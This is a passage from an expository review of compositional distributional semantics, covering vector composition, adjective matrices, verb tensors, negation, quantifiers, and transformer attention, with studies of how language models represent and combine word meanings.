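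To test the methods, Mitchell and Lapata used verbs whose sense depends on the subject. For example, "glowed" is close in meaning to "burned" when the subject is a fire and to "beamed" when it is a face. They paired each of 15 such verbs with four subjects and two near-synonyms, only one of which fitted a given subject. Then 49 volunteers rated the similarity of sentence pairs such as "the fire glowed" and "the fire burned".

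Addition failed to separate the synonyms that fitted from those that didn't, with an average cosine similarity of 0.59 for both. With multiplication, the averages were 0.42 and 0.28. The correlation with the volunteers' ratings was 0.04 for addition and 0.17 for multiplication, while a method that ignored the subject got 0.08. A weighted mixture of addition and multiplication reached 0.19, which was not significantly better than multiplication alone. The correlations are low partly because the task is hard. Each volunteer's ratings had an average correlation of only 0.40 with those of the others.

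Their 2010 study used short phrases of three kinds and gave higher correlations:

| | Adjective and noun | Two nouns | Verb and object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Multiplication | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Main word only | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Phrase counted as one word | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| People | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

For pairs of nouns, multiplying the word vectors matched human judgments as closely as people agreed with one another. Multiplication also did better than vectors built by counting the contexts of the whole phrase, probably because any particular phrase is much rarer than its words. For adjective-noun phrases, adding the adjective's vector to the noun's gave worse results than using the noun's vector alone.

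But the advantage of multiplication depends on the kind of vector. Mitchell and Lapata repeated the test with vectors from a topic model, in which each word belongs to a few topics and has values close to zero for the rest. Multiplying two such vectors gives mostly values close to zero, and the correlation for adjectives and nouns dropped to 0.25, compared with 0.37 for addition. Multiplication also can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because the order in which the vectors are multiplied doesn't change the result.

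### Adjectives as matrices

Adding or multiplying word vectors treats adjectives and nouns alike, but they do different jobs. In Montague's semantics, an adjective is a function that takes the meaning of a noun and returns the meaning of a phrase. Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, applied this idea by representing a noun as a vector and an adjective as a matrix (a square table of numbers) that turns the noun's vector into the phrase's vector.

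Take *fake gun*, with invented numbers and just two coordinates. The first measures how often an expression occurs in talk about injury, and the second how often it occurs in talk about the theater. *Gun* is (5, 1), and the matrix for *fake* is

| | from injury | from theater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| to injury | 0.2 | 0 |
| to theater | 0.6 | 1 |

Each row of the matrix gives one coordinate of the phrase. The injury coordinate is 0.2 × 5 + 0 × 1 = 1, and the theater coordinate is 0.6 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 4, so *fake gun* is (1, 4). The 0.6 makes the matrix more powerful than elementwise multiplication, which can only scale each coordinate separately. It carries part of the noun's injury coordinate over to the phrase's theater coordinate, so the more strongly a noun is associated with injury, the more strongly its fake version is associated with theater.

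Baroni and Zamparelli learned the matrices from 2.8 billion tokens of text. For each adjective, they collected the phrases containing it, computed a 300-dimensional vector for each phrase as if it were a single word, and used regression to find the matrix that best turned the noun vectors into the phrase vectors. A 300 × 300 matrix has 90,000 entries, but some adjectives had only about 200 example phrases. To avoid fitting noise, they used a form of regression that first condenses the noun's 300 coordinates into 50.

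Baroni and Zamparelli tested the method on 26,440 phrases with 36 adjectives. For each phrase, they trained the adjective's matrix without that phrase, predicted the phrase's vector, and ranked about 41,000 words and phrases by their similarity to the prediction. A good prediction should put the phrase's actual vector near the top. Its median rank was 170 with matrices, 257 with addition and 448 with the noun's vector unchanged. With elementwise multiplication, the median fell outside the first 1,000, even though they used the original, uncompressed vectors, on which multiplication worked better. They suspect compression hurts multiplication because compressed vectors can contain negative numbers, which don't multiply sensibly.

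A median of 170 out of 41,000 is good but far from exact, and for 27% of the phrases the actual vector was not in the top 1,000. Some of these failures may be due to the corpus. The actual vector for *young photo* was nearest to *important song*, whereas the predicted vector was nearest to *young image*. The method did best with very common adjectives, such as *new* (median rank 34), which have many meanings but also provide the most examples.

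Matrices can also reflect word order. An old fake coin is an imitation made long ago, while a fake old coin may have been made last week. Multiplying the vector for "coin" by the matrices for "old" and "fake" generally gives different results in different orders, whereas adding the three words' vectors gives the same result in any order.

### Verbs as tensors

Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, extended the idea to whole sentences by matching the shape of a word's meaning to its grammatical type. They took the types from pregroup grammar, a system that the mathematician Joachim Lambek devised. A noun has the type n, a statement has the type s, and a transitive verb has the type

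nʳ s nˡ

The nʳ stands for a noun missing on the left, and the nˡ for a noun missing on the right. In "dog bites man", each noun cancels the neighboring gap:

n (nʳ s nˡ) n → s

Only s is left, so the string is a grammatical statement. "Dog man bites" is not one, because its second gap stays open.

Each cancellation has a counterpart in the vectors. The verb is a tensor, here a three-dimensional block of numbers with one direction for the subject, one for the object and one for the sentence. Coordinate j of the sentence's vector is

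sentenceⱼ = Σᵢ Σₖ subjectᵢ · verbᵢⱼₖ · objectₖ

where the sums run over all coordinates i of the subject and k of the object.

Suppose that a sentence has one coordinate, which measures how ordinary the event is, and that *dog* is (1, 0) and *man* is (0, 1). With a single sentence coordinate, the verb is a flat table. Here is an invented one for *bites*, with subjects in the rows and objects in the columns:

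| | *dog* | *man* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *dog* | 3 | 8 |
| *man* | 1 | 2 |

With these simple vectors, the sum picks out one entry of the table. "Dog bites man" gets 8 and "man bites dog" gets 1, so the method distinguishes the two sentences, which addition could not do. If the entries are all 0 or 1 and each vector stands for one individual, the table is Montague's function for the verb. Coecke and colleagues showed in this way that a Montague-style semantics is a special case of theirs. Their method also puts all sentences in one space, whatever their grammatical structure, so cosine similarity can compare any two of them. An earlier proposal by Clark and Stephen Pulman could compare only sentences with the same structure.

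The difficulty is size. If nouns and sentences both have 300 dimensions, a transitive verb needs one 300 × 300 table for each of the 300 sentence coordinates:

300 × 300 × 300 = 27,000,000

One verb therefore needs as many numbers as the vectors of 90,000 nouns combined. *Give*, which takes a giver, a gift and a recipient, would need 300⁴, or 8.1 billion. A corpus rarely has enough text to determine so many numbers, because it contains only a small fraction of the possible subject-object pairs for any verb. Coecke and colleagues presented the mathematics and left a practical implementation for later.

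In *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, Emerson (2020) sees a general conflict here between what linguists want to express and what computers can handle. Language models resolve it by combining the word vectors in a sentence through attention, an operation that uses the same learned weights for all words instead of a separate tensor for each verb.

### Negation

Adding the vector for *not* shifts every sentence by the same amount in the same direction. "The soup is hot" and "The soup is not hot" stay close together because they differ by only that one vector, although one is true exactly when the other is false. As with *hot* and *cold*, more text won't fix this, because the two sentences occur in similar conversations.

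Coecke and colleagues did not try to learn *not* from text. They reasoned that it is a logical word and set its meaning by hand. In a sentence space with two coordinates, one for false and one for true, *not* is the matrix

| | from false | from true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| to false | 0 | 1 |
| to true | 1 | 0 |

which swaps the two. This works perfectly as long as the coordinates are truth values. It's much less clear what *not* should swap in a space of 300 coordinates learned from co-occurrence.

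Their example with degrees of meaning also has an odd result. They define *likes* as three quarters *loves* and one quarter *hates*. Negation swaps these proportions, so "John does not like Mary" comes out as one quarter *loves* and three quarters *hates*. This is right only if John hates Mary whenever he doesn't love her, which leaves no room for indifference.

### Quantifiers

Quantifiers, words such as *every*, *some* and *most*, cause a similar problem. "Every dog is an animal" is true and "every animal is a dog" is false, but addition and elementwise multiplication can't distinguish them. The ordinary vector for *every* doesn't help much either, because the word can go with nearly any noun, so its neighbors reveal little about what it does. In logic, *every* only compares two sets, and a vector for *dog* doesn't contain the set of dogs.

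The tensor approach could in principle provide a separate operation for each quantifier. *Pregroup Grammars, their Syntax and Semantics* (2021) cites 2019 work in which Jules Hedges and Sadrzadeh used further algebra to add quantifiers to the framework. As with *not*, the mathematicians then specify the logical behavior instead of deriving it from the corpus. Raffaella Bernardi and colleagues studied short phrases with quantifiers in 2013, but Boleda still counts function words such as quantifiers among the hard cases.

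### Small elephants and alleged thieves

The simplest logical rule for adjectives takes the overlap of two sets, so that a red car is anything that is both red and a car. The rule fails for many other adjectives. A small elephant isn't a small animal, a fake gun isn't a gun, and an alleged thief may not be a thief. Mitchell and Lapata add that John can be a good neighbor and a lawyer without being a good lawyer. Some qualities that make a good lawyer, such as refusing to compromise, could make a bad neighbor.

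Montague treated adjectives as functions that apply to noun meanings, so that *small* in *small elephant* can mean small for an elephant. This permits the right inferences, but Baroni and Zamparelli object that formal semantics offers no guidance on how to construct these functions.

Averaging vectors gives the wrong size for a *small elephant*. On the invented size scale from the discussion of semantic projection, *small* and *mouse* were at 1, *horse* at 2 and *large* at 3. If *elephant* is also at 3, averaging puts a small elephant at (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 and a large mouse at (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, so both are the size of a horse. A matrix for *small* could do better, because it can shrink the size coordinate by a fifth instead of pulling every noun toward the same point. A small elephant would then be at 2.4 and a small mouse at 0.8.

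Formal semanticists consider *alleged* especially difficult because it concerns what people believe or claim, not just how things are. Yet Boleda reports that composition methods handled phrases like *alleged killer* about as well as phrases with ordinary adjectives. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict how people use the phrase, since they will also mention courts, evidence and lawyers. But the resulting vector has no obvious way to represent the fact that an alleged killer may not be a killer.

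Some adjectives are harder to model with logic than with vectors. Baroni and Zamparelli mention that a red Ferrari is red on the outside, a red watermelon on the inside, and a red traffic light only in its signal. Westera and Boleda add that a red cat is orange. Vector models don't require a separate rule for each case, because the differences show up in the contexts where the phrases occur, and composition methods capture such effects fairly well.

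### Idioms

The meaning of *kick the bucket*, "to die", doesn't come from the meanings of its words. Such idioms are exceptions to compositionality, and a logical system has to list each one as if it were a single long word. Mitchell and Lapata describe compositionality as a gradual scale that runs from *black hair* through *take advantage* to *kick the bucket*.

Distributional methods can do the same by counting the contexts of the whole phrase, if it is frequent enough. Timothy Baldwin and colleagues used this in 2003 to study how far a phrase's meaning comes from its parts. If the phrase occurs in very different contexts from its words, it is probably an idiom. But "kick the bucket" can also be meant literally, and a single vector for the phrase mixes the two meanings. Only the surrounding sentence can separate them.

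### Does similarity need to deliver truth conditions?

In 2020, Boleda judged that composition worked well for short phrases made of content words, where even adding the word vectors was "surprisingly good". Function words and longer expressions remained difficult. Boleda uses the phrase *red box* to illustrate the gap between expression meaning and speaker meaning. The phrase normally refers to a box that is red, but people sorting things by color into identical brown boxes can use it to mean the brown box that holds the red things. No corpus could supply that meaning in advance, since it depends on what those people are doing at the time.

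Westera and Boleda draw a more radical conclusion from this distinction, that truth conditions, entailment and reference don't belong to the meaning of words and sentences. In their slogan, "words do not refer, speakers do". They therefore disagree with most researchers, who regard the lack of these things as a defect of word vectors that logic should repair.

One of Westera and Boleda's examples is "Jack and Jill got married", which hearers take to mean that the two married each other. That isn't part of the sentence's meaning, because adding "to each other" isn't redundant and adding "to their respective childhood friends" isn't contradictory. They conclude that intuitions about what would make a sentence true are really intuitions about what a typical speaker would mean by it. What all the uses of an expression have in common is too loose for a logical definition, but a word vector can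 cover it because it is an abstraction over those uses.

They also argue that a vector for *cat* represents the word, not the animal. Being a cat entails being an animal, but being the word *cat* rules out being the word *animal*. On this view, adjusting word vectors to encode entailment makes them worse models of what words mean, even if the result is useful.

Westera and Boleda argue that people's ability to understand endless new sentences shows only that they can work out what a speaker would mean by a new sentence, not that the meanings of expressions must be compositional. A hearer of "the red cat is chasing a mouse" might first combine *red* and *cat* by something like vector composition, then identify the particular cat and the event, and only then combine the cat and the event in a logical structure.

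Their case is persuasive for words like *red* and *married*, whose contribution varies from one occasion to the next. It is weaker for *not* and *every*, which do nearly the same thing in every use. A hearer who didn't know that *not* reverses the truth of a statement would misunderstand it almost every time. An abstraction over all the uses of *not* ought to include that fact, but the vectors that programs compute from its neighboring words don't.

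Even if truth conditions belong to what speakers mean rather than to words, a listener also still has to work them out. A person who tells an assistant "not every guest eats meat" expects at least one vegetarian dish, and the assistant has to infer that from the words. In the neural networks that Westera and Boleda describe, the word vectors form only the first layer, and later layers make such inferences by combining the vectors with each other and with the context.

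## How do language models build the meaning of a sentence?

A language model starts with one fixed vector for each token and changes it layer by layer according to the other tokens in the text. By the last layer, the vector for *bank* in "the river bank" differs from the vector for *bank* in "the bank loan". Almost all current language models do this with a transformer, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017.

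Fixed vectors like these, or those from word2vec, are called static embeddings. The transformer's layers turn them into contextual embeddings, each representing one occurrence of a word in its sentence.

### Following *bank* through a transformer

The model looks up the static embedding of each token and combines it with information about the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately.

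For the attention step, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much weight the other token gets, and the other token's value is what it contributes. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the standard formula:

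Attn(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The symbols are as follows:

- Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, which hold the queries, keys and values.
- QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key.
- d_k is the number of coordinates in a key. Longer vectors tend to have larger dot products, and dividing by √d_k corrects for this.
- softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in that row.

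This example uses invented numbers for the phrase "the river bank". The word vectors have two coordinates, one for water and one for money. *Bank* is (1, 1) because it occurs in both kinds of text, *river* is (3, 0), *loan* is (0, 3) and *the* is (0, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, each token's value is the same as its word vector. The keys have four coordinates, so √d_k is 2.

| | *the* | *river* | *bank* |
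| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dot product of its key with the query of *bank* | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| divided by 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| exponential | 1 | 7.39 | 2.72 |
| weight | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 |
| value | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

The weighted sum of the values is (2.24, 0.24). The model adds this to *bank*'s original vector, giving (3.24, 1.24). In "the bank loan", if *loan* gets the weight that *river* had, the result is (1.24, 3.24). The two occurrences of *bank* started with identical vectors and now have a cosine similarity of 0.67. The cosine similarity between *bank* and *river* in the first phrase has risen from 0.71 to 0.93.

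A real model repeats the attention step many times. RoBERTa, a 2019 model from Facebook in the BERT family, has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. Each layer has 12 attention heads that work in parallel with different matrices, so one head can link a noun to its adjective while another links a verb to its subject.

The feed-forward step multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix. That function lets the model respond to combinations of features. For example, the model can add the meaning "sloping ground" to the vector only if the vector indicates both *bank* and water, which no weighted sum could do.

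BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so in "the bank loan", *loan* can affect the vector for *bank* even though it comes later. Models that generate text, such as GPT, compute each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it, so *bank* can affect the vector for *loan* but not the reverse.

Researchers can watch a word's vector change as a sentence grows by using a model that reads in both directions. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, did this with garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation that they must then correct. In "The old man the boats", for instance, *man* looks like a noun until the reader gets to *the boats*. Storer and Zimmerman gave RoBERTa each sentence one word at a time and recorded how far the vectors moved with each new word.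 The vectors were disrupted around the words that confuse human readers and then recovered. A classifier using these movements could almost perfectly distinguish garden-path sentences from clearer versions, but it failed when the researchers scrambled the order of the movements.

### Which heads tell the meanings apart

The attention formula shows how *river* could change a model's representation of *bank*, but not whether trained models separate meanings this way. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) looked for attention heads that do this in Pythia, a family of models with public copies from many stages of training. The study used pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and people's ratings of how related the two uses of *lamb* are.

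A model's two vectors for *lamb* should be far apart when people consider the meanings unrelated. The distances between vectors accounted for 15% of the variation in people's ratings of how related the meanings were in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, 52% in a model with 410 million, and 60% in one with 6.9 billion. The figure for people was 64%. In the smallest model, one attention head in the third layer directed, on average, 76% of its attention from the ambiguous noun to the word that settled its meaning. This share grew during training at about the time the model got better at separating the meanings.

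Rivière and Trott then disabled the heads they had identified, and the models, especially the smallest, got worse at separating the meanings. This is causal evidence that the models use these heads to separate them. However, the heads in the smallest model depended heavily on the clue's position and part of speech. They became less reliable when the researchers put "kind of" between the adjective and the noun, or used a verb as the clue. Several heads in the 410-million-parameter model were much less affected by such changes.

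### How much meaning is in the static layer?

If the later layers can compute what a word means in its sentence, the static embedding might not need to contain any meaning. It could just be a label that identifies the word. Some philosophers and psychologists similarly think that people understand what a word means on each occasion without storing a fixed meaning for it, a view François Recanati has called meaning eliminativism.

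Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether RoBERTa works this way. They sorted the static embeddings of all 50,265 tokens in its vocabulary into 200 clusters of nearby vectors. They set aside 74 clusters that were very small or contained only symbols and word fragments. Of the rest, they judged 67 to be clear examples of clusters with a shared meaning, such as body parts, clothing, family relations and time zones. One cluster contained informal expressions such as *yeah* and *okay*, and another contained words for division, such as *split* and *separated*. In many of the others, the tokens shared only a grammatical feature, such as the ending *-ing*.

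Because these labels depend on their own reading of the clusters, the researchers also ran a statistical test using existing word ratings on five measures. For each measure, they checked whether a cluster's ratings were distributed differently from those in 100,000 random samples of the same size.

| Measure | What it captures | Clusters that differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concreteness | whether the word names something people can perceive | 60 |
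| Age of acquisition | the age at which people learn the word | 36 |
| Valence | how pleasant the word is | 27 |
| Iconicity | how far the word's form resembles its meaning, as in *boom* | 9 |
| Taboo | how far it is a swear word | 6 |

Seventy-three clusters differed on at least one measure. Some differences were large. In a cluster with words such as *horrible* and *disgusting*, 79% of the rated words fell into the three least pleasant of eight bands, compared with 18% of all rated words. The results for iconicity and taboo are weaker. Grindrod and Grindrod saw no iconic theme in the nine clusters, and two of the six taboo clusters had only one rated word each. Age of acquisition is also closely related to how common a word is.

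The results for valence and concreteness are still hard to explain if the static embeddings are just labels. Grindrod and Grindrod conclude that language models need a store of word meanings. Their evidence shows that RoBERTa has such a store, but showing that it needs one would require removing the information and testing what the model could no longer do.

Static embeddings acquire much of this structure early in training. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) studied 339 saved copies of two models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. They compared the distances between static embeddings with human similarity ratings and with grammatical categories. The match peaked or leveled off after about 15% of training, although the vectors kept changing long afterward. One of the largest later changes was that rare technical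 nouns moved closer to their plurals. The 100 most common words settled first, while less common words kept traces of their random starting values to the end.

These embeddings also distinguish similarity from association better than older word vectors. In Pythia, their correlation with human ratings was 0.56 for similar pairs such as *car* and *truck*, but only 0.21 for associated pairs such as *car* and *road*. For GloVe, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. This may be because a transformer can handle associations in its attention layers, whereas GloVe has to fit everything it learns about a word into one vector.

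### Is a language model still a distributional model?

A language model's last step is much like skip-gram. The model takes the dot product of the final contextual embedding with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. Basic skip-gram does the same with the vector of a single word. In a transformer, many layers compute the vector, which reflects the whole preceding text and its order.

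Mickus (2024) argues in *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis* that language models are distributional models in the full sense, meaning that they assign probabilities to the words that could fill a gap in a text, derive those probabilities from a corpus, and can apply them to new text. Given "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM", a good language model will give most of the probability to days of the week. Harris's replacement test would also group these words together, as it does *oculist* and *eye-doctor*.

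Arai and Tsugawa consider distributional semantics insufficient to explain how language models behave. They prefer the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferential semantics, in which the meaning of a sentence depends on what people may infer from it. Part of their argument is that older methods count co-occurrences, while language models learn by predicting tokens. This is a weak argument because skip-gram also learns by prediction, and Levy and Goldberg showed that it fits nearly the same quantity as the counting methods. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that their proposal could count as an extension of distributional semantics.

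They also discuss a more important difference, training on human feedback. Companies that build chat assistants collect people's judgments about which of several answers is better and adjust the model to produce answers people prefer. These judgments are not part of the distribution of words in a corpus. Mickus leaves out models trained in this way, so the definition covers models that have only learned to predict text, not finished assistants.

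Experiments can test how much of a model's success comes from knowing which words occur together. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after randomly reordering the words in every sentence. This destroys the grammar but preserves which words share a sentence. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on labeled examples of each test task, with the words in normal order.

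The model trained on scrambled sentences scored only 3.3 percentage points lower on average than the normal one. A model trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, with no information about which words occur together, scored 18 points lower. Even on PAWS, a test of whether two sentences with nearly the same words in different orders mean the same thing, scrambling the training sentences reduced accuracy only from 94.5% to 89.7%. A model that could not represent word positions scored 57.2%.

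Sinha and colleagues conclude that distributional information explains much of the benefit of pretraining, the initial training on unlabeled text. Their result also implies that either most of the tests require little knowledge of word order or the models can learn what they need during fine-tuning. The models pretrained on scrambled text did worse, however, on tests of grammar that required no further training.

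*The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits of Masked Language Model Pretraining* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2023) separated the effects more cleanly with an invented language. Every meaning in it had two synonyms, an A word and a B word. Chiang and Yogatama made two sets of rules for which meanings tend to follow each other. In one corpus, they chose between the synonyms at random, so both had the same neighbors, as the distributional hypothesis requires. In the other, they used only A words with one set of rules and only B words with the other, so synonyms appeared in different contexts.

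They pretrained a small transformer on each corpus and then fine-tuned it to recognize certain patterns of meanings. When the fine-tuning examples contained both A words and B words, the model that had seen synonyms in shared contexts needed fewer examples. When the examples contained just A words, only that model could recognize patterns made of B words. This advantage faded as the number of fine-tuning examples grew.

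The distributional hypothesis did not explain the results when the words stayed the same but the meanings followed each other according to the other set of rules. In that case, both pretrained models did better than one without pretraining, and sharing contexts between synonyms gave no extra benefit, so something else about pretraining must have helped.

Chiang and Yogatama found the same limit in BERT. They replaced words and phrases in test sentences with paraphrases and measured how much the fine-tuned model's answer changed. They also measured how much BERT's predictions of the surrounding words differed between the two expressions before fine-tuning. If the model generalized by recognizing expressions with similar distributions, the two measures should have risen and fallen together, but their correlation was below 0.15. The study used small models and tested only synonyms, so it doesn't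 show what larger models do.

The dispute is therefore partly about what "distributional" means. Mickus's label fits a model trained only to predict text, because the model learns only from which tokens occur in which contexts. But the distributional hypothesis is only that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, which explains just part of what a model can learn from those contexts.

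### The systematicity challenge

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were a poor theory of the mind, based on the link between understanding "John loves Mary" and understanding "Mary loves John", which they called systematicity. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) reconstructs the argument with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire".

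In a logical system, "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" becomes introduced(Ann, Bill, Claire). The formula has a separate symbol for each person, so a system that can represent it can also swap the names to get "Bill introduced Ann to Claire", or replace *Ann* with *someone* to infer "Someone introduced Bill to Claire". A neural network may represent the whole sentence as one pattern of numbers, with no separate part for Ann. It could then learn the original sentence without being able to represent the one with the names swapped.

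Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why all human minds behave systematically, without denying that a network could. Suppose a language has only four sentences: "Ann likes Ann", "Ann likes Bill", "Bill likes Ann" and "Bill likes Bill". A network could store a list of all four and behave perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why nobody understands just three of them. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that networks needed a special design to explain this, and proposed combining a vector for each word with a vector for its role in the sentence. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) suggests that language models have developed something similar without such a design, because parts of their processing are nearly as discrete as symbols. The paper concedes that its definition of "nearly discrete" is fuzzy.

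Later researchers mostly tested behavior. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network has to translate into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes two steps. Networks that had learned "walk twice" and "run twice", but had only seen "jump" on its own, mostly failed on "jump twice". COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, has networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Some test sentences use familiar words in new roles, such as when a noun that was always a subject in training appears as an object. Networks did very well on ordinary test sentences and much worse on these.

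Lake and Baroni returned to the challenge in 2023 with a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a small transformer on many tiny invented languages. In one, *fep* might mean a colored disc and *blicket* might mean "repeat the disc before this word three times", so "fep blicket" would mean three discs. Each training example contained several phrases with their translations, followed by a new phrase for the network to translate. To do well, the network had to work out each language's rules from the translated phrases. Lake and Baroni reported that it then handled new combinations about as systematically as people given the same task, and presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

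Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree. They found that the network had trouble with rules only slightly different from those in its training, and that it was unsystematic even on many problems of the kind it was trained on. The training languages all had exactly four words for discs and three for rules, and no phrase stood for more than eight discs. The people in the experiment needed no such preparation. Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Lake and Baroni never explain why their training should guarantee systematic behavior. This objection applies to large language models too, but the failures are those of one small, specialized network.

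### Testing composition in pretrained models

SCAN and COGS depend on controlling what a network has seen in training. This is hardly possible with a large language model, whose training text may already contain the combinations that a test treats as new. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) avoids the problem by showing the model every combination and asking it to write down the rule.

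In their task, a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each position in the string has two possible letters, so there are 16 strings, and each letter sets four cells of the grid. The model receives all 16 strings with their grids and must write a Python program that generates the grids. A compositional program needs only eight short rules, one for each letter. A program that lists the 16 cases also gives the right output but is not compositional. The score runs from 0 for such a list to 100 for the shortest set of rules, with deductions for errors.

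| | Each letter controls a row | A 2 × 2 block | A column | Four random cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rules are equally simple in all four versions, but rows are much easier to notice because a row's cells are next to each other in the text. With random cells, OpenAI's o3-mini made almost no errors, but its programs were nearly as long as a complete list of the cases, the kind of lookup table that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. It may still have been able to find the rules, since a list is also a correct program. GPT-4o usually wrote short programs that got nearly every grid wrong. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

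Composition can occur even within a single word, when a model receives the word in pieces. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) studied 3,432 words that six models can read either whole or in two pieces, such as *limit* and *li* + *mit*. They combined the vectors of the two pieces, rotated all the combined vectors together to match the whole-word vectors as closely as possible, and checked whether each combined vector was closest to that of the right word. In every model, adding the vectors worked better than multiplying them.

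Addition worked best in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, and hardly worked beyond the first layer in the Llama 3 models. When Llama processed both pieces together, so that attention could combine them first, the sum matched the whole word well in the middle layers. Different models therefore seem to build words in different ways.

### Composition in the vectors but not in the answers

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared the answers that models give about phrases with the information in their internal vectors. They used three tasks:

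- AddOne tests whether a sentence still entails the original after someone adds an adjective. "The runner set a new record" entails "The runner set a record", but "The alleged thief was arrested" does not entail "The thief was arrested".
- PLANE tests whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- CompComb tests whether a model is misled by the form of a word. A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not.

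They tested four families of models, each with a base version, a version tuned to follow instructions and a larger version. The table gives scores out of 100 on two of the tasks.

| | AddOne: base | tuned | larger | CompComb: base | tuned | larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 78.0 | 18.0 | 78.5 | 66.7 | 72.6 | 45.9 |
| CodeLlama | 78.5 | 75.4 | 54.9 | 95.6 | 71.1 | 93.3 |
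| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.6 | 20.9 | 12.6 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 78.5 | 29.6 | 59.8 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 45.2 |

Using larger models or instruction tuning often made performance worse here, though both usually improve it. On PLANE, all 12 scores were between 33 and 43.

Some of the scores may have come from models giving the same answer every time. Five of the 12 models got exactly 33.33 on PLANE, which is scored with a weighted F1 that combines precision and recall for each possible answer and averages the results. If half of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" gets 2/3 for that answer and 0 for the other, or 33.33 on average. Three models also got exactly 78.49 on AddOne, the score that always giving the same answer would produce if that answer were right about 85% of the time. The best results on AddOne may therefore not reflect any understanding of adjectives.

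The models' internal vectors gave steadier results than their answers. For AddOne and PLANE, Dhar and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the vectors in every fifth layer. For CompComb, they compared the vectors' cosine similarities. The results were consistently above chance for all models, and for AddOne and PLANE they were usually best in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models represent how adjectives and nouns combine but do not reliably use this information in their answers.

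That conclusion is plausible, but the probes are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. A probe could also do well on AddOne just by learning which adjectives, such as *alleged*, tend to cancel the noun. Sinha and colleagues found that probes for grammar sometimes did almost as well on models trained on scrambled sentences as on models trained on normal ones. The models Dhar and colleagues tested are also small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024, so their erratic scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

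Other experiments have found the same gap between what a model's vectors represent and what it answers by changing part of the model. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be *are* because the subject is *keys*. Early in its training, Pythia 1B gave *is* a higher score than *are*. A model's output vectors turn its final vector for a phrase into a score for each possible next word. When the researchers kept the early model's final vector but used the output vectors from the end of training, *are* got the higher score. The early model already represented whether the subject was singular or plural, but its output vectors did not yet turn that information into the right scores.

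In small models that He and colleagues trained, making the output vectors learn faster closed this gap sooner. These gaps occur early in training, so they may have a different cause from those that Dhar and colleagues found in finished models.

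## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Some critics of language models consider experiments on the models' vectors and answers irrelevant to this question, because they think a system that has only processed text cannot attach meaning to it, however well it performs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed said that a model could gain some real understanding of language from text alone.

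### Harnad's dictionary

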